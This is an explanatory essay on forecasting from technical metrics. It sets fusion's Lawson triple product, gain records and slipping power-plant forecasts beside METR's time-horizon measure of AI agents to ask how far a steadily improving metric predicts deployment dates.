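# Technical metrics and deployment dates: what fusion's record says about forecasting AI agents

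## What is a technical metric, and when does a technology count as deployed?

Nuclear fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones, and governments have funded research aimed at fusion power stations since the 1950s. Over those decades, experiments improved by large factors on the field's usual score, the triple product (the fuel's density times its temperature times how long it holds its heat). Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, report further progress. Meanwhile, the expected date of the first commercial reactor moved further into the future. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, looks back on 60 years in plasma physics and recalls that the reactor was expected to be 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, and 20 years away when they were 20 years old.

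Many forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) now come from reading a date off a fairly steady curve of rising scores. Whether the date means anything depends on what the score measures and which event the date is supposed to mark.

### From a metric to a date

A technical metric is a number that tracks how well a technology performs in tests. Examples include fusion's triple product, a solar cell's efficiency (the share of incoming sunlight it turns into electricity), and the percentage of exam questions an AI model answers correctly.

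Trend extrapolation extends a metric's past growth to the date when it reaches a chosen threshold. If the metric doubles every *d* years, stands at *m* today and has to reach *M*, the wait in years is *d* × log₂(*M*/*m*), the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings left. A metric that stands at 10 in 2026 and doubles every two years needs three doublings to reach 80, so the forecast is 2032. If the doubling time is really three years, the forecast becomes 2035. With the original two-year doubling time, raising the threshold to 160 adds one doubling and moves the forecast to 2034. I suspect much of the method's appeal is that getting the threshold wrong by a factor of two shifts the forecast by only one doubling time.

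Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) treats extrapolation more carefully, though it studies the costs of technologies rather than their test scores. It models each of 53 technologies as a random walk with drift, in which the logarithm of the cost changes each year by a constant average amount plus a random shock. A forecast from this model should be given as a range, which widens the further ahead it extends.

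A requirement is anything that must be in place before people can deploy a technology, including things the metric leaves out. For fusion, the triple product is part of the Lawson criterion, which gives the combination of fuel temperature, density and confinement time that a plasma needs for a given energy gain. In *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, Wurzel and Hsu (2021) call this criterion only one of many equally important factors in whether a fusion concept becomes commercially viable.

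A bottleneck is the unmet requirement that is holding deployment back at a given time. It need not be technical. For example, the International Energy Agency (IEA) says proven insulation and other building materials sell slowly partly because landlords and tenants have different incentives. The agency also expects the prospects of small modular nuclear reactors to depend on whether communities welcome them. Once engineers or regulators remove one bottleneck, another unmet requirement limits deployment, and a metric that closely followed the old bottleneck may have little to do with the new one.

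### Four events with four dates

A technology's "arrival" can mean at least four events, and forecasts often fail to distinguish them. The table defines each event and gives its date for silicon solar cells.

| Event | Definition | Silicon solar cells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Laboratory demonstration | The technology works under test conditions | 1954, at Bell Laboratories |
| First deployment | It does paid or operational work outside tests for the first time | 1955 (telephone lines) or 1958 (a satellite) |
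| Profitable deployment | It earns more over its lifetime than it costs | 1970s for remote sites; around 2020 for large German solar parks without subsidy |
| Wide adoption | A large share of those who could use it do so routinely | 2009 in Germany, on one definition |

*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs the timelines of 13 technologies and is the source for much of this history. Bell Laboratories built its silicon cell in 1954, although physicists had known the underlying effect since the 1870s. A year later the company used the cells to power telephone lines in Georgia. Under a strict definition that might be only a field trial, and a safer choice for first deployment would be the satellite Vanguard 1, which ran a radio transmitter on solar cells from 1958. For electricity generation, the paper counts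 only commercial units that supply the grid, which puts the market introduction of solar power in Germany in 1991. The choice of definition alone therefore moves the date of first deployment by more than 30 years.

Profit is harder to date because it depends on the customer and on who is paying. Solar panels were profitable on offshore oil platforms in the 1970s, where the alternative was to keep replacing batteries. On the German grid they competed with large power stations, and for many years owners made money because the law guaranteed them a price. Large solar parks without subsidy came about a decade after 2009, the year Gross and colleagues give for widespread use. Subsidy can therefore make a technology widely used before it is profitable on its own, so the four events need not happen in the order of the table.

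Wide adoption has no agreed threshold. Gross and colleagues found published definitions ranging from 1% to 50% of a market, and chose the year when a technology first reaches 20% of its peak use. They acknowledge that if use is still growing, the latest figure has to stand in for the peak, which makes adoption look earlier than it was. German solar capacity has more than doubled since they wrote, so the same rule would now give a somewhat later year than 2009.

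How widely deployed a technology appears also depends on whether one counts sales or things in use. Grubler (2016) points out that catalytic converters, which clean car exhaust, were in all new American cars within a year but took 10 years to reach 80% of the cars on the road. In Brazil, cars that run on either petrol or ethanol made up about 90% of new purchases in 2009. In 2010 they were 40% of registered cars, and ethanol supplied 18% of the energy used in road transport.

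Fusion forecasts have the same ambiguity. In a study of how scientists' expectations changed, Takeda (2023) counted the years remaining until demonstration separately from the years remaining until commercialisation.

### Cost and the experience rate

Profit depends on cost, which tends to fall as production grows. The experience rate is the percentage by which a technology's cost falls each time cumulative production doubles. If the first unit costs 100 and the experience rate is 20%, the second unit costs 80, the fourth costs 64, and the 1,024th, after ten doublings, costs about 11. At a rate of 5%, the 1,024th unit still costs about 60.

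An experience rate, unlike an ordinary trend, does not include time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares Moore's law, which in its general form relates cost to time, with Wright's law, which relates cost to cumulative production. To get a date from Wright's law, a forecaster also has to predict how fast people will build the technology. This is difficult for a technology with no commercial units, because its cost falls through production, but production depends on the cost falling. The rate itself may also be a guess. *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*, an article from the British engineering institution IET, covers an ETH Zurich study whose researchers argue that earlier work assumed too high a rate for fusion.

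### The metrics of AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. To repair a program, for example, it might read the code, edit a file, run the tests and try again if they fail. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages the loop of actions and results. The same model can do better or worse with a different scaffold, so a score measures the performance of the two together.

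A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare AI models. Most benchmarks give a percentage, which is poorly suited to extrapolation because it cannot pass 100 and because a test that is hard for one generation of models may be trivial for the next.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It has grown exponentially since 2012, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks and Safeguards*, a summary of a review by more than 100 experts. Training compute measures an input, and a developer could waste much of it. Forecasters still extrapolate it, usually with a second assumption about how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

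The time horizon is an attempt at a metric without a ceiling. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), using 170 tasks. The procedure has three steps:

1. Skilled people attempt the tasks, and METR records how long the successful ones take.
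2. An agent attempts the same tasks, several times each.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time, and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A two-hour horizon therefore refers to the time people need for a task, and the agent may finish in a fraction of that. The agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who already knows the project.

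The success rate matters a great deal to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised. In *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, tdo (2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but 25 minutes at 80%. Both numbers come from the same curve (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). Extending that curve to 99% gives a horizon of about half a minute, but this is only an extrapolation. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

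The calculation at the start of this section also works for AI, given a horizon and a doubling time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast from January 2026, when the longest measured 50% horizon was about five hours and horizons had been doubling slightly less than twice a year since 2019. Two doublings would give 20 hours, so the trend implied somewhat less than that by the end of 2026. Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, guessed 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and within weeks considered that guess much too low. The same trend put a horizon of 40 hours, a working week, three doublings away, in the second half of 2027.

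Time horizons are an uneven measure of AI capability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps in the way a thermometer does, so a curve's shape may depend as much on the measure as on the AI. METR also considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

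### The question

When METR published the first time horizons in 2025, it acknowledged in a blog post accompanying the paper that capabilities were rising very quickly in some sense, but that it was unclear how this corresponded to real-world impact. Fusion researchers could have written much the same about the triple product.

The date of each of the four events (laboratory demonstration, first deployment, profitable deployment and wide adoption) is the date when the metric reaches its threshold plus a lag, the time needed to meet the remaining requirements. The lag can be negative, as when solar cells were used on satellites while still too expensive for the grid. Extrapolation estimates only the date of the threshold. The question is therefore how much a forecaster can learn from a predictably improving metric about the date of each event.

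## What do fusion's Lawson metrics measure, and how did they improve?

The triple product is a better technical metric than most because physicists can calculate the value it has to reach, so forecasters who extrapolate it don't have to guess the threshold. The calculation takes a few lines of algebra and starts with what happens when two nuclei fuse.

### The fuel, and two ways to hold it

The easiest fusion reaction to start combines two heavy forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. Their nuclei merge into a helium nucleus and a neutron, which together weigh slightly less than the originals. The missing mass becomes 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The neutron carries 14.1 MeV of this and the helium nucleus carries 3.5 MeV. The neutron has no electric charge and flies out of the fuel, while the helium nucleus is charged and heats the particles around it by colliding with them.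 Only about a fifth of the energy therefore helps to keep the reaction going.

Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which requires very high temperatures. Physicists state these temperatures as energies, in thousands of electronvolts (keV). One keV is about 11.6 million degrees Celsius, and magnetic reactor designs aim for 10 to 20 keV. At such temperatures, electrons separate from nuclei and the fuel becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles that would cool at once if it touched a solid wall.

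Magnetic confinement uses strong magnetic fields to keep the plasma off the walls of a doughnut-shaped vessel. Most of the record-setting machines are tokamaks, which make part of the field by driving a current through the plasma. A stellarator uses external coils of a complicated shape instead of that current. In both, the plasma has a very low density. When the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in Britain, set its record for scientific gain in 1997, the fuel had about a millionth of the density of air and kept its heat for half a second.

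Laser confinement instead uses extremely dense fuel, held together very briefly. The main machine is the National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. Its 192 laser beams enter a small metal can and heat the inner walls until they give off X-rays. The X-rays blow away the surface of a capsule two millimetres wide that holds frozen deuterium and tritium, and the recoil drives the rest of the capsule inwards. A hot spot forms at the centre and starts to fuse. If it gets hot enough, the helium nuclei it produces heat the colder fuel around it until that fuses too. Only the fuel's own inertia holds it together. In a NIF shot (a single firing) in August 2021, the hot spot lasted about 90 trillionths of a second and was about 500 billion times as dense as JET's plasma.

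### The ignition condition

A fusing plasma gains heat from the helium nuclei it produces and loses heat to its surroundings. If the gain matches the loss, the plasma stays hot without outside heating, a state called ignition. The British physicist John Lawson worked out this energy balance in a secret 1955 report, and Wurzel and Hsu extend it to modern experiments. A simplified version takes four steps. It assumes a cubic metre of plasma at temperature *T* that contains *n* nuclei, half deuterium and half tritium, and *n* electrons.

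1. Each particle carries 3*T*/2 of energy on average. With 2*n* particles, the cubic metre holds 3*nT* of heat.
2. If *τ* is the energy confinement time, the time the plasma would take to lose that much heat at its present rate, the loss per second is 3*nT*/*τ*.
3. Any deuterium nucleus can react with any tritium nucleus, so the number of reactions per second is (*n*/2) × (*n*/2) × ⟨*σv*⟩. The last factor is the reactivity, which measures how readily the nuclei fuse and depends on the temperature. Each reaction leaves the helium nucleus's energy, *ε* = 3.5 MeV, in the plasma. Self-heating is therefore *n*²⟨*σv*⟩*ε*/4 per second.
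4. At ignition the two rates are equal: *n*²⟨*σv*⟩*ε*/4 = 3*nT*/*τ*. Dividing by *n* and rearranging gives

*nτ* = 12*T* / (⟨*σv*⟩*ε*)

At 15 keV, 12*T* is 180 keV and *ε* is 3,500 keV, so their ratio is 0.051. The reactivity at that temperature is about 2.7 × 10⁻²² cubic metres per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives *nτ* ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre. A tokamak with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre would have to hold its heat for 1.9 seconds. At 10³¹, roughly the density in a laser-driven hot spot, the same condition needs only about 20 trillionths of a second. (Real laser shots need about three times the simple value, because the hot spot also has to ignite the fuel around it.)

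The calculation ignores the X-rays that any hot plasma emits. At 15 keV these carry away about a twentieth of the self-heating, but the share grows as the plasma cools. Below 4.3 keV the radiation exceeds the self-heating, and a plasma whose X-rays escape cannot ignite at any density.

Multiplying *nτ* by the temperature gives the triple product, here about 2.9 × 10²¹ keV s/m³. With radiation included, Wurzel and Hsu put the lowest value that allows ignition at the same 2.9 × 10²¹, at 14 keV. Including *T* is useful because density times temperature is half the plasma pressure that the magnets have to hold. It also helps that between roughly 10 and 20 keV the reactivity grows about as fast as the square of the temperature, so the triple product needed for ignition, 12*T*²/(⟨*σv*⟩*ε*), hardly changes. Only within that range can the triple product replace separate values for density, temperature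 and confinement time.

Lawson's own target was easier than ignition. He asked what gain a pulsed reactor would need to be useful, assumed that a third of the output energy could be turned back into useful form, and arrived at a gain of 2. Most people now use "Lawson criterion" to mean the ignition condition, and Wurzel and Hsu advise specifying which criterion is meant.

### From the triple product to the gain

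Short of ignition, experimenters have to make up the missing heat. Scientific gain is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy delivered to the fuel or its target. It follows from the same balance. Suppose the triple product stands at a fraction *x* of the ignition value for its temperature. Self-heating then covers a fraction *x* of the losses, and outside heating has to cover the remaining 1 − *x*. Total fusion energy is five times the self-heating, so, if the plasma absorbs all the outside heating,

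gain = 5*x* / (1 − *x*)

A triple product at a sixth of the ignition value gives a gain of 1, or breakeven. Half gives 5, and four fifths gives 20, which is about what Wurzel and Hsu think a practical magnetic fusion power station would need. At the full ignition value the gain is infinite, because the plasma no longer needs outside heating. Gain rises faster as the triple product nears ignition. Doubling the triple product from a twelfth of the ignition value to a sixth takes the gain from 0.45 to 1, whereas doubling it from a half takes the gain from 5 to infinity. A smooth trend in one metric can therefore look flat or extremely steep in the other.

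The formula suits magnetic machines, whose plasmas absorb about 90% of the heating. But in experiments like NIF's, only about 0.6% of the laser energy heats the hot spot. Such a shot stays far below breakeven unless it ignites, at which point its gain can rise sharply.

### Magnetic records

ZETA, a British experiment that squeezed plasma with an electric current, reached a triple product of 9 × 10¹⁴ in 1957. Tokamaks took over at the end of the 1960s. The table shows some of their records, compiled by Wurzel and Hsu, and the factor by which each falls short of 2.9 × 10²¹.

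| Date | Tokamak | Fuel temperature (keV) | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Times short of ignition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 0.3 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 145,000 |
| 1974 | TFR, France | 0.95 | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2,200 |
| 1978 | Alcator A, United States | 0.8 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 120 |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.5 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 24 |
| 1991 | JET, Britain | 18.6 | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | 4.8 |
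| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 43 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 3.7 |

Between T-3 and TFTR (the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, at Princeton), the record triple product grew almost 40,000-fold in 26 years. That is an average of about 50% a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years. But growth slowed markedly, from a doubling every 1.2 years until 1984 to one about every four years from then until 1995.

Extrapolating these trends would have predicted an ignition-grade triple product far too early. In 1984 the gap was 4.6 doublings, which at 1.2 years each implied a date around 1990. In 1995 the gap was 1.9 doublings, which implied 1998 at the long-run rate and about 2003 at the slower recent rate. When Wurzel and Hsu updated their compilation in August 2025, TFTR's record still stood, 30 years after the shot. (Their table dates it to February 1995, their text to 1996.) They list two tokamaks as likely to beat it,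 SPARC in the United States, projected for 2027, and ITER in France, projected for 2039.

The record for scientific gain in a magnetic machine is almost as old. In October 1997 JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating, a gain of 0.63. Magnetic fusion's scores stopped climbing in the 1990s. Every record in the table came from a different machine, so the pace of improvement partly reflected how quickly governments paid for new ones.

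JET set new records for total energy before it closed in 2023, releasing 59 megajoules (MJ) in a shot in 2021 and 69 MJ in one in 2023, at gains of 0.33 and 0.37. Its operators designed these campaigns to show longer pulses and prepare for ITER rather than to break the records for gain or the triple product, so neither metric reflected their progress.

Stellarators are still improving, from a lower base. Japan's Large Helical Device reached 5.2 × 10¹⁹ in 2008. *Overview of Wendelstein 7-X High-Performance Operation* (Grulke, 2025) reports that Germany's Wendelstein 7-X held 1.12 × 10²⁰ for two seconds. The best stellarator result has therefore only slightly more than doubled in 17 years. It is now about the same as Alcator C's in 1984, though Alcator C's plasma kept its heat for only a twentieth of a second.

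### Laser records

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026), Livermore's director, Kim Budil, recalls that John Nuckolls, who proposed laser fusion in the 1960s, expected it to take about 1,000 joules of laser energy. It took two million, 2,000 times as much. This error doesn't contradict Lawson's condition, which specifies the state of the plasma but not how large a machine people need to produce it.

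Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025) explains why ignition took more laser energy than Nuckolls estimated. The Shiva laser delivered 10,200 joules in 1977, ten times his figure, but its capsules imploded poorly because its infrared light created fast electrons that heated the fuel too early, and hot fuel resists compression. The Nova laser of 1986 used ultraviolet light and delivered up to 40,000 joules, still far too little. The laboratory broke ground on NIF in 1997, and its first attempts at ignition there failed in 2011 and 2012.

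The next table lists each new record for scientific gain in Wurzel and Hsu's data, whichever method produced it.

| Date | Machine | Fusion output | Heating or laser input | Scientific gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 1991 | JET | 1.7 MW | 14 MW | 0.12 |
| May 1994 | TFTR | 9.3 MW | 34 MW | 0.28 |
| October 1997 | JET | 16 MW | 26 MW | 0.63 |
| August 2021 | NIF | 1.3 MJ | 1.9 MJ | 0.69 |
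| December 2022 | NIF | 3.1 MJ | 2.05 MJ | 1.5 |
| July 2023 | NIF | 3.9 MJ | 2.05 MJ | 1.9 |
| February 2024 | NIF | 5.2 MJ | 2.2 MJ | 2.4 |
| February 2025 | NIF | 5.0 MJ | 2.05 MJ | 2.4 |
| April 2025 | NIF | 8.6 MJ | 2.08 MJ | 4.1 |

No experiment improved on JET's gain for almost 24 years, and then NIF raised the record sixfold in less than four. NIF's earlier results gave little indication of this. Its best gain rose from about 0.009 in late 2013 to 0.03 in late 2019, doubling roughly every three and a half years. At that rate, breakeven would have taken five more doublings and come around 2038, some 16 years after NIF reached it in December 2022.

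The jump came from the feedback in step 3 of the derivation. Helium nuclei heat the fuel, hotter fuel reacts faster, and faster reactions release more helium nuclei. Below a certain point, the hot spot flies apart before the feedback takes hold. Past that point, small improvements greatly increase the energy released. In February 2021, a NIF shot released 0.17 MJ. Designers then shrank the capsule slightly and narrowed the holes through which the beams enter the can. In August, a shot with the same laser energy released 1.3 MJ.

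This sensitivity also makes single records noisy. A shot in September 2022 released 1.2 MJ, less than the August 2021 shot. In 2025, the February shot released 5.0 MJ and the April shot 8.6 MJ, although both used the same improved capsule design, in which the amount of tungsten in the shell rises and falls gradually instead of changing abruptly. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the difference to a better-made target and better laser delivery. AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026) summarises a review in which NIF physicists attribute the programme's overall progress to better simulations and diagnostics, better capsules, and an increase in laser energy from 1.9 to 2.2 MJ.

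*National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) reports that debris from the higher-gain shots has damaged NIF's final optics, so the facility has temporarily cut its maximum laser energy to 1.9 MJ. As of February 2026, no shot had beaten the April 2025 record. An upgrade to 2.6 MJ, due in 2032, is meant to release more than 30 MJ per shot, a gain of about 12. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a laser fusion power station would need a gain of around 100.

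Scientific gain, even at 4, leaves out most of the electricity used for a shot, which engineering gain includes. Kritcher (2023), in *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF*, gives the energy drawn from the wall for the December 2022 shot as over 300 to 400 MJ, about a hundred times what the fusion released.

### Where the triple product misleads about physics

A higher triple product does not always mean a higher gain. TFTR's record shot of 1995 had a gain of 0.16. JET's best shot of 1997 had four times that gain, although its triple product, about 4.7 × 10²⁰, was some 40% lower. TFTR's triple product was higher because its fuel was at 43 keV, but a higher triple product reliably brings a higher gain only between about 10 and 30 keV.

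A high triple product is easier to misread when the fuel is too cold. Higher density can make up for shorter confinement, and vice versa, because only their product enters the ignition condition. Neither can make up for low temperature in the same way, because the reactivity collapses when the fuel is too cold. MagLIF, an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, uses a huge electric current to crush a metal cylinder of magnetised fuel. One of its shots in 2018 exceeded 10²¹ keV s/m³, which puts it level with the line for a magnetic gain of 1 on Wurzel and Hsu's chart of records over time. But that line assumes fuel at about 20 keV, and MagLIF's was at 2.6 keV. The chart therefore makes MagLIF look near breakeven, though its fuel was far too cold. Wurzel and Hsu warn readers to check the temperature behind any triple-product claim.

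In laser fusion, the triple product stops being a useful measure of progress once the fuel burns. A NIF shot in August 2017 had a triple product of 1.7 × 10²² and a gain of 0.03. A shot in August 2021 had a slightly lower triple product, 1.6 × 10²², but a gain of 0.69. The difference was the temperature, which had risen from 4.5 to 10.9 keV. Burning fuel also blows itself apart sooner, and the hot spot's lifetime fell from 154 to 89 trillionths of a second. In the best shots since then, the triple product has fallen as the gain has risen. Wurzel and Hsu therefore end NIF's line on the chart at August 2021 and plot scientific gain separately.

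Sources disagree about which machine holds the triple product record. *Wendelstein 7-X sets new performance records in fusion research* (Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, 2025) credits JET and the Japanese tokamak JT-60U with the highest triple products and does not mention TFTR. Research groups use different methods to calculate the confinement time of a plasma that is still heating up. Wurzel and Hsu convert the figures to a common method, which probably explains the disagreement.

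The name "confinement time" is also misleading, because it measures how well the plasma is insulated, not how long the pulse lasts. In Wendelstein 7-X's record shot of 2017, it was 0.22 seconds. In May 2025 the same machine held a high triple product for 43 seconds by firing about 90 frozen hydrogen pellets into the plasma. Putting those 43 seconds into the formula in place of a confinement time of 0.22 seconds would inflate the result almost 200 times. Wurzel and Hsu say that advocates of particular designs sometimes make this mistake, especially in unpublished material.

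Used correctly, the triple product does not rise with pulse length, although a power station would need long pulses. JET's gain of 0.63 is the value at the peak of the shot. The institute first announced the 43-second result as a world record for long pulses, then learned that JET, before it closed, had reached similar values for up to 60 seconds, in results its team had not yet published. Researchers are still studying how the pellets helped. *Pellet-Size Scaling of Quasi-Steady-State Plasma Performance in Wendelstein 7-X* (2026) compares experiments in which the pellet size varied by accident, and finds that larger pellets were associated with more stored energy. The pellets create a steep density gradient, which suppresses the turbulence that carries heat out of the plasma. The standard model of how pellets evaporate did not correctly predict where in the plasma they would leave their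 fuel.

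## How did the promised dates for fusion power move?

While fusion's record triple product rose almost 40,000-fold between 1969 and 1995, the expected date of a working plant moved back by about two decades. The slippage rate is the number of years a promised date moves back per calendar year. If experts in 2000 promise a power station for 2030 and experts in 2010 promise it for 2035, the date has moved back five years in ten, a rate of 0.5. At a rate of 1 the wait never gets shorter, as in the old joke that fusion is always 30 years away. Turchi remembers a worse pattern, in which the wait was always as long as the research programme was old. In 1960, a programme that started in 1950 would have promised a reactor for 1970, and in 1970 it would have promised one for 1990, a rate of 2.

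Suppose a plant is promised in *A* years, and the promised date slips by *s* years every calendar year. If *s* stays below 1, the plant can still arrive, but later than promised. Each calendar year shortens the promised wait by only 1 − *s* years, so the actual wait is *A*/(1 − *s*). A plant promised in 20 years would take 40 years at a slip rate of 0.5 and 200 years at a rate of 0.9.

Calculating a rate requires two forecasts of the same event, and fusion's forecasters often had different events in mind.

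### Forecasts from 1955 to 1990

Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided over the first United Nations conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy, made the first famous forecast in August 1955. Time's *The Atomic Future* reported that he expected fusion to supply useful electricity by 1975 and considered this conservative. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, expected uranium to remain the standard reactor fuel for some time. According to the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, Bhabha predicted in the speech itself only that scientists would discover a method for the controlled release of fusion energy within 20 years. The agency considers this true "in some sense" because tokamaks confined plasma at 1 keV within that time. That laboratory result does not support the forecast of electricity, since the best tokamak of 1974 was still 2,200 times short of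 ignition.

In February 1968 David Rose, a fusion researcher at MIT, estimated that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might need another 20 to 30 years to reach the grid, which would be between about 1993 and 2003. Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* revisited the forecast half a century later, when optimistic estimates put the first plants on the grid no sooner than 2040. Both forecasts are for power reaching the grid, so they can be compared directly. Measured to 2040, the date moved back 37 to 47 years in 50, or 0.74 to 0.94 years per year.

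Three years after Rose, Richard Post, who worked on magnetic confinement at the Livermore laboratory, gave a more optimistic estimate. Post (1971), in *Fusion*, expected first applications in the 1980s and full swing by 1990. He was encouraged by new experiments, including the Soviet tokamak T-3, whose plasmas he thought were not far from what a reactor needed. He was right that confinement would improve quickly, but T-3 was about 145,000 times short of ignition. His forecast also depended on the next five years of physics going well, the budget growing, and engineering work expanding.

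The US Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) estimated when a demonstration reactor could operate on each of five budgets. With level funding, a practical system might never exist. With slowly growing funding, a reactor could operate early in the 21st century, and the reference case gave 1998. An accelerated programme would bring the date forward to the early or mid-1990s, and granting every reasonable request at once would bring it to around 1990. The plan put the total cost at roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars.

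In September 1980 Congress passed the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, which set a national goal of operating a demonstration plant at the turn of the century. Congress wrote in the act that a lack of money, rather than technical barriers, was limiting progress, and that the fusion budget should double within seven years. That November, Physics Today reported that the Department of Energy had opposed an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious.

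Congress had also made the goal easier. ERDA's planners wanted the demonstration reactor to produce power at a competitive cost, whereas the Act said a demonstration plant need not compete with other energy sources. But a 1983 report by Congress's auditors at GAO, *Status Of DOE’s Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act*, described the same plant as one that would show fusion's economic viability. The auditors also found that the Department of Energy no longer planned to build the plant, since the 1983 budget was 24% below the level in the Act. In 1985 the department described a working reactor by 2000 as the goal of an earlier period, when the country feared an energy crisis.

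In March 1990, *A Plan for the Development of Magnetic Fusion Energy* (Baldwin, Brolin and colleagues, 1990) proposed a new schedule that moved the demonstration plant to about 2020. That date also depended on funding of about $600 million a year from the mid-1990s.

| Made in | Forecaster | Event | Date given | Years away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1955 | Bhabha, as reported by Time | Useful electricity from fusion | 1975 | 20 |
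| 1968 | Rose | Fusion power on the grid | About 1993–2003 | 25–35 |
| 1971 | Post | First applications | 1980s | 9–18 |
| 1976 | ERDA, reference case | Demonstration reactor with competitive power | 1998 | 22 |
| 1980 | U.S. Congress | Demonstration plant, competitive or not | About 2000 | 20 |
| 1990 | Baldwin and colleagues | Demonstration plant with net electricity | About 2020 | 30 |

Between the plans of 1976 and 1990, the target date for the demonstration plant moved back 22 years, a slippage rate of 1.6 years per year, so the plant was eight years further away in 1990 than in 1976. The rate would be higher if the 1990 plan had kept ERDA's requirement of competitive power. Yet Baldwin and colleagues calculated that experiments raised fusion's power gain more than 10,000-fold over the same 14 years. The experiments used plasmas of pure deuterium, and the gain was calculated as if the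 fuel had contained tritium.

Funding never reached even the lowest budget for which ERDA's planners gave a date, and by 1990 it had fallen to less than half its 1977 level. The actual path was closest to the level-funding case, in which the planners expected there might never be a power system. The plan was therefore not wrong on its own terms, but it was of little use to anyone who wanted a date and could not predict what Congress would spend.

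### Forty-five published forecasts

A handful of famous forecasts may not be typical, so Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 with a forecast of how many years it would take for fusion to be ready. They searched scholarly databases for phrases such as "years away" and "always years" and used the middle value when a writer gave a range. They sorted the forecasts by whether they referred to the first plant to send fusion power to the grid or the first commercial plant, judging from context where the writer had not specified.

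The curve they fitted for the first plant gives waits of 19.3 years in 1992, 28.3 in 2002, 27.8 in 2012 and 17.8 in 2022. Adding each wait to its year gives the date that researchers expected at the time.

| Year of forecast | Fitted wait (years) | Implied date of first plant | Slippage rate over previous ten years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 | – |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 | 1.9 |
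| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 | 0.95 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 | 0 |

The promised date for fusion power slipped by almost 30 years between 1992 and 2022, and all of that delay came in the first 20 years. Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke about fusion always being 30 years away is technically wrong. Their figures also support a less optimistic reading, because the wait in 2022 was only a year and a half shorter than in 1992. Commercial plants looked much further off, with a fitted wait that peaked at 53 years in 2001.

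The first row of the table has almost no data behind it. The only statement about a first plant from before 2000 is "Fusion energy was 10 or 20 years away", in a 1989 Livermore report. The past tense suggests the writer may have been recalling an older promise. Without that report, there would be no evidence for a 19-year wait in 1992 or for a slippage rate of 1.9 in the following decade.

The data on commercial plants have a different problem. At least ten of the 26 statements are versions of the joke that fusion is always 30, 40 or 50 years away, which is what a search for "always years" would find. Takeda and colleagues assume that anyone who repeats the joke agrees with it. They recorded a 2011 book as a forecast of 50 years, although its author wanted to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away.

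Some of the coding is inconsistent too. They coded a 2021 article about firms that promise reactors in the 2030s as a forecast of 19 years, and a 2022 article about firms that expect no grid power before the 2030s as a forecast of 8 years. Another entry gives 2035 as the date of a first power plant, but that was when ITER was then scheduled to produce a burning plasma, and ITER will not generate electricity. Two more entries come from successive editions of McCracken and Stott's *Fusion: the Energy of the Universe*, which said in 2005 and again in 2012 that a plant could be supplying the grid within 30 years. Repeating the sentence moved the date from 2035 to 2042, a slippage rate of exactly 1.

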